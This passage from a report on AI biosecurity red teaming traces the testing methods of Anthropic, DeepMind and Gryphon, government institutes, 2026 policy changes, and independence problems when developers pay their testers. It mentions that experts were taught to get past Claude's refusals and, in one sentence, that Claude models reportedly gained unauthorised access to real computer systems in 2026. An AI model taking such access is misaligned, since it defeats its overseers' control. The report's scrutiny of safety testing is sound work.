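The Frontier Model Forum published its red teaming guide in October 2023, with a case study from each of its four founding members. Anthropic's is the only one devoted entirely to national security. Google DeepMind's describes a very different method, in which a language model wrote test questions for DeepMind's Gopher chatbot and an automated scoring model picked out the harmful answers. This produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies, with no expert reading them one by one. The guide recommends none of the four cases over the others, so it is evidence that the companies described their methods to each other, but not that the others adopted Anthropic's.

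The guide made Anthropic's conclusions sound like the industry's. The Stack's *OpenAI, peers warn in Red Team report that AI could support "misuse" of biology* reported that the Forum had warned of biological misuse within 36 months. Of the four companies' case studies, only Anthropic's contains that forecast. Anthropic had also changed its wording since July. It now wrote about what "future generations" of models could do, and left out its earlier judgement that the effects were probably small at present.

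In a later issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum offered an "initial taxonomy" of biological safety tests, sorted by method and subject, to help its members and outside experts use the same terms. At the time, the industry had not agreed on those terms or on a standard test.

Gryphon's staff probably did more than any document to spread the method. Anthropic had published only an outline of the 2023 exercise, but the people who wrote the rubric could take their experience to the next client. Casagrande wrote in December 2023 that his firm was working with the developers of "leading (and niche)" models. With several of them, it was creating tests that developers could run continually to keep unsafe models from reaching the public. He did not name the developers, but OpenAI worked with Gryphon on its January 2024 trial, which used research tasks and a marking rubric that Gryphon had written.

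It isn't clear how much of the original rubric Gryphon reused. Anthropic may have kept the rights to the questions, and a trial with human participants needs different ones anyway. But even with new questions, Gryphon would have relied on the experts' earlier judgement about which gaps in knowledge matter most. If that judgement was wrong, several companies may now share the same mistake.

Deloitte (2024) announced on 29 April 2024 that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join it. Deloitte mentioned Gryphon's work on how AI changes biological and chemical risks, but not Anthropic. A year later, Deloitte graded the attack plans that participants wrote in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. Former Gryphon staff probably did at least some of the grading, two years after the team's first project for Anthropic.

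### Governments that wanted their own tests

Britain set up its Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team to assess the risks of advanced AI, at about the end of June 2023. According to the Taskforce's *second progress report* (2023), several large AI companies had promised it early and deeper access to their models in June. Anthropic's post came out at the end of July, so it can't have prompted those promises. Officials could have heard about the findings privately, but the briefings Dario Amodei mentioned to the Senate were for American officials and private research institutes.

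The British government had its own reason for wanting outside tests. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (September 2023), it argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop them, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". This could be read as a criticism of exercises like Anthropic's, in which the developer organised the test and reported the results.

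At first, the taskforce could not have done such tests alone. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the department had one full-time frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. By the end of October, the team had 150 years of combined experience. In the meantime, the taskforce made agreements with 11 partner organisations, including Gryphon.

Gryphon's task was apparently different from its work for Anthropic, so its inclusion is weaker support for the template claim than it seems. IT Security Guru (2023) reported that the firm would help identify the potential of language models as a tool for rapid progress in the life sciences. Another partner, Faculty AI, was to study how much models could help a novice who wanted to do harm, which is much closer to Anthropic's question.

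It was also hard to find a neutral third party. Gryphon was advising the government while several AI companies were paying it to test their models or write tests for them. This doesn't mean the firm gave either side bad advice. Few people had the right knowledge, and a government that refused to work with anyone who had advised an AI company might have found no suitable biologists.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems over two years, in fields that included chemistry and biology. According to its *Fourth progress report*, it has also released Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use. Other laboratories can use Inspect without seeing any sensitive questions, which partly avoids the problem of sharing tests.

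In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that the British institute and its American counterpart had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, and that it had used their analysis to decide the model's safety level. Both institutes worked under voluntary agreements.

The clearest case of a government borrowing from Anthropic is in nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, tests Claude for nuclear and radiological knowledge in a classified setting. Anthropic wrote that it had shared what it had learned about identifying and reducing risks from other weapons, and that the agency had adapted this to nuclear risks. Government staff do the red teaming themselves, which avoids the difficulty with security clearances that Anthropic ran into in 2023. All of this comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in being seen as a model for others.

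It seems almost certain that AI companies would be testing for biological dangers today even if Anthropic had never hired Gryphon. OpenAI already had biological risk experts, the White House commitments covered biosecurity, and Britain wanted access to the models. Without the exercise, testing would probably have started later and been less thorough. Anthropic would have had no results of its own to base its biology rules on, and Gryphon might not have become the firm that several developers turned to.

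### From the 2023 exercise to a 2026 system card

The table shows how much expert-led testing developed between the 2023 red teaming and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026.

| | 2023 exercise | Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model | Outside biosecurity experts, taught by Anthropic's staff | Experts and non-experts |
| Main methods | A rubric, open questioning and the first automated tests | Red teaming, which counted for most of the conclusion, and other evaluations |
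| Danger levels | No published level | Two published thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 |
| What Anthropic published | A short post with no scores | A system card with a judgement on each threshold |
| Outside check on the conclusion | None in public | A published review by MCNAIR |
| What followed | New training, filters and briefings for officials | Strict safeguards against help with known weapons |

The thresholds are probably the biggest improvement. In 2023, readers could learn that the risk was "likely small" but not what Anthropic would have counted as large. They can see in 2026 how CB-1 and CB-2 are defined and whether Anthropic thinks the model has reached them, so they can at least dispute the definitions.

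Testing with non-experts fills another gap, and Anthropic had also run controlled comparisons with an earlier Mythos model. But the conclusion depended mostly on red teaming, so Anthropic still relied mainly on people's judgement of a model's answers.

The baseline for measuring danger has also changed. In the 2023 RSP, Anthropic used search engines and textbooks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests measuring help with novel weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Under that standard, the models that alarmed Casagrande are part of the baseline. This is reasonable in one way, since people have had access to similar models for years, but it leaves out any danger those models added.

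#### A weaker promise

Anthropic weakened the promise attached to the tests as they became more thorough. The 2023 commitment to pause applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic also refused to count competitors' models as part of the existing risk, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that can help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that every developer present a strong argument that such a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Every three to six months, it also publishes Risk Reports explaining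 why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It can take competitors' models into account if it publishes an analysis of them. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

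This argument has some merit, since a pause by one company would not have stopped the operator who moved his biology questions from Claude to other companies' models. But every developer can make the same argument about its competitors, and if they all do, a bad test result won't stop any of them. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that a slowdown might be necessary. By March 2025, Anthropic was presenting its testing as something that "helps us move faster, not slower".

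### Experts whom the developer chooses and pays

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was paid to test a company's chatbot in the summer of 2025. He later told The New York Times that its answers one evening shook him so badly that he went for a walk to clear his head. He thought the safeguards the company added afterwards were not enough. His confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company.

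Relman's verdict on the product is hard to assess. He may not have known about protections that a tester can't see, such as account monitoring, and the company can't defend itself without revealing who it is. He might also have wanted restrictions that would have hindered honest scientists. The newspaper doesn't report whether he tested the chatbot again after the changes. Anthropic's 2023 standard for an ASL-3 model would have barred its release if experts could still get seriously dangerous help from the finished version, but Relman's client may have had no such rule.

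His account is much better evidence about the arrangement. An expert found a serious problem, the company decided how much to do about it, and the expert could not name the company. The public heard about the test the following spring. Customers still can't avoid the product, and outside researchers can't check whether the safeguards have improved.

In the 2023 exercise, too, Anthropic chose the experts, paid them, taught them how to get past Claude's refusals, and decided what to publish. Casagrande ended his statement to Schumer's forum by saying he was cheered by how much attention the leading AI companies were giving the problem and glad they had hired his firm. He probably meant it, but few contractors would attack their clients on such an occasion.

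Payment didn't obviously soften his assessment of the models, since he described their abilities in more alarming terms than Anthropic had. But a firm that sells tests for a danger also gains if people think the danger is serious, so an alarming report could be biased too.

Financial auditing has a similar weakness, since companies generally choose and pay their own auditors, but it has rules to limit the damage. Deloitte's announcement about Gryphon ends with a standard notice that accounting rules may prevent the firm from selling certain services to clients for whom it does audit-type work. AI testing had no such rule, so Gryphon could test a company's model, run its workshops and write its later tests, which gave Gryphon some reason to defend its earlier work.

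#### What needs to be secret

Much of the secrecy is justified. Lazzaro notes that some people worry that publicising a model's weaknesses will only help adversaries. Relman asked The New York Times to leave out the name of the pathogen and other details.

Publishing the company's name wouldn't help anybody build a weapon, but there is still an argument for keeping it confidential. Testing is mostly voluntary, and a company that expected each bad result to make headlines could hire less critical experts or none at all. A confidential warning that leads to some new safeguards is better than no warning. This argument would be much weaker if the law required testing, because companies could no longer avoid embarrassment by skipping the tests.

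In June 2024, Anthropic named Thorn as its partner on child safety and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue as its partner on elections, but it named no partner for weapons risks. Withholding the experts' names may protect them from people who want their knowledge, but it also prevents readers from judging whether they were the right people or had other ties to the company.

Kevin Esvelt, who was free to speak, named the companies whose chatbots he had tested, and they had to answer him in public. He also said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to cover a particular threat to agriculture. The newspaper could check this claim and found that the filters still did not fully cover the threat, but nobody can check Relman's client in the same way.

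#### Reviewers with more freedom

Anthropic's 2026 policy gives outside reviewers of its Risk Reports more independence than the experts had in 2023. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic employees. Anthropic says it should also not choose teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

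Under similar terms, Relman could probably have named the company and explained broadly why its safeguards were inadequate. Gryphon might have met the income condition because it had many government clients, but it would have been a poor choice of reviewer for tests it had helped design.

These rules cover people who review Anthropic's reports, not the experts it hires to test its models, and a reviewer who only reads a report depends on the tests Anthropic chose to run. The policy's section on external review doesn't state who pays the reviewers. Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself require a full review, unless the trust asked for one. MCNAIR's review of the chemical and biological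 judgement on Mythos 5.1 therefore seems to have gone beyond the minimum.

Anthropic describes external review as an experiment, because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for it. It had been calling for impartial third parties since July 2023, and in June 2024 asked governments to encourage a market for professional red teaming, with certificates for firms that met shared standards. It has also begun to use outside investigators after accidents. When it reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, it planned an independent review with METR, which grew out of ARC Evals.

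The British institute comes closest to the neutral tester that its founders wanted in 2023. The government pays for it, and it chooses its own staff and methods. But it needs the companies' permission to test a model before release. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic considered the institute's findings alongside its own and decided the model's safety level itself.
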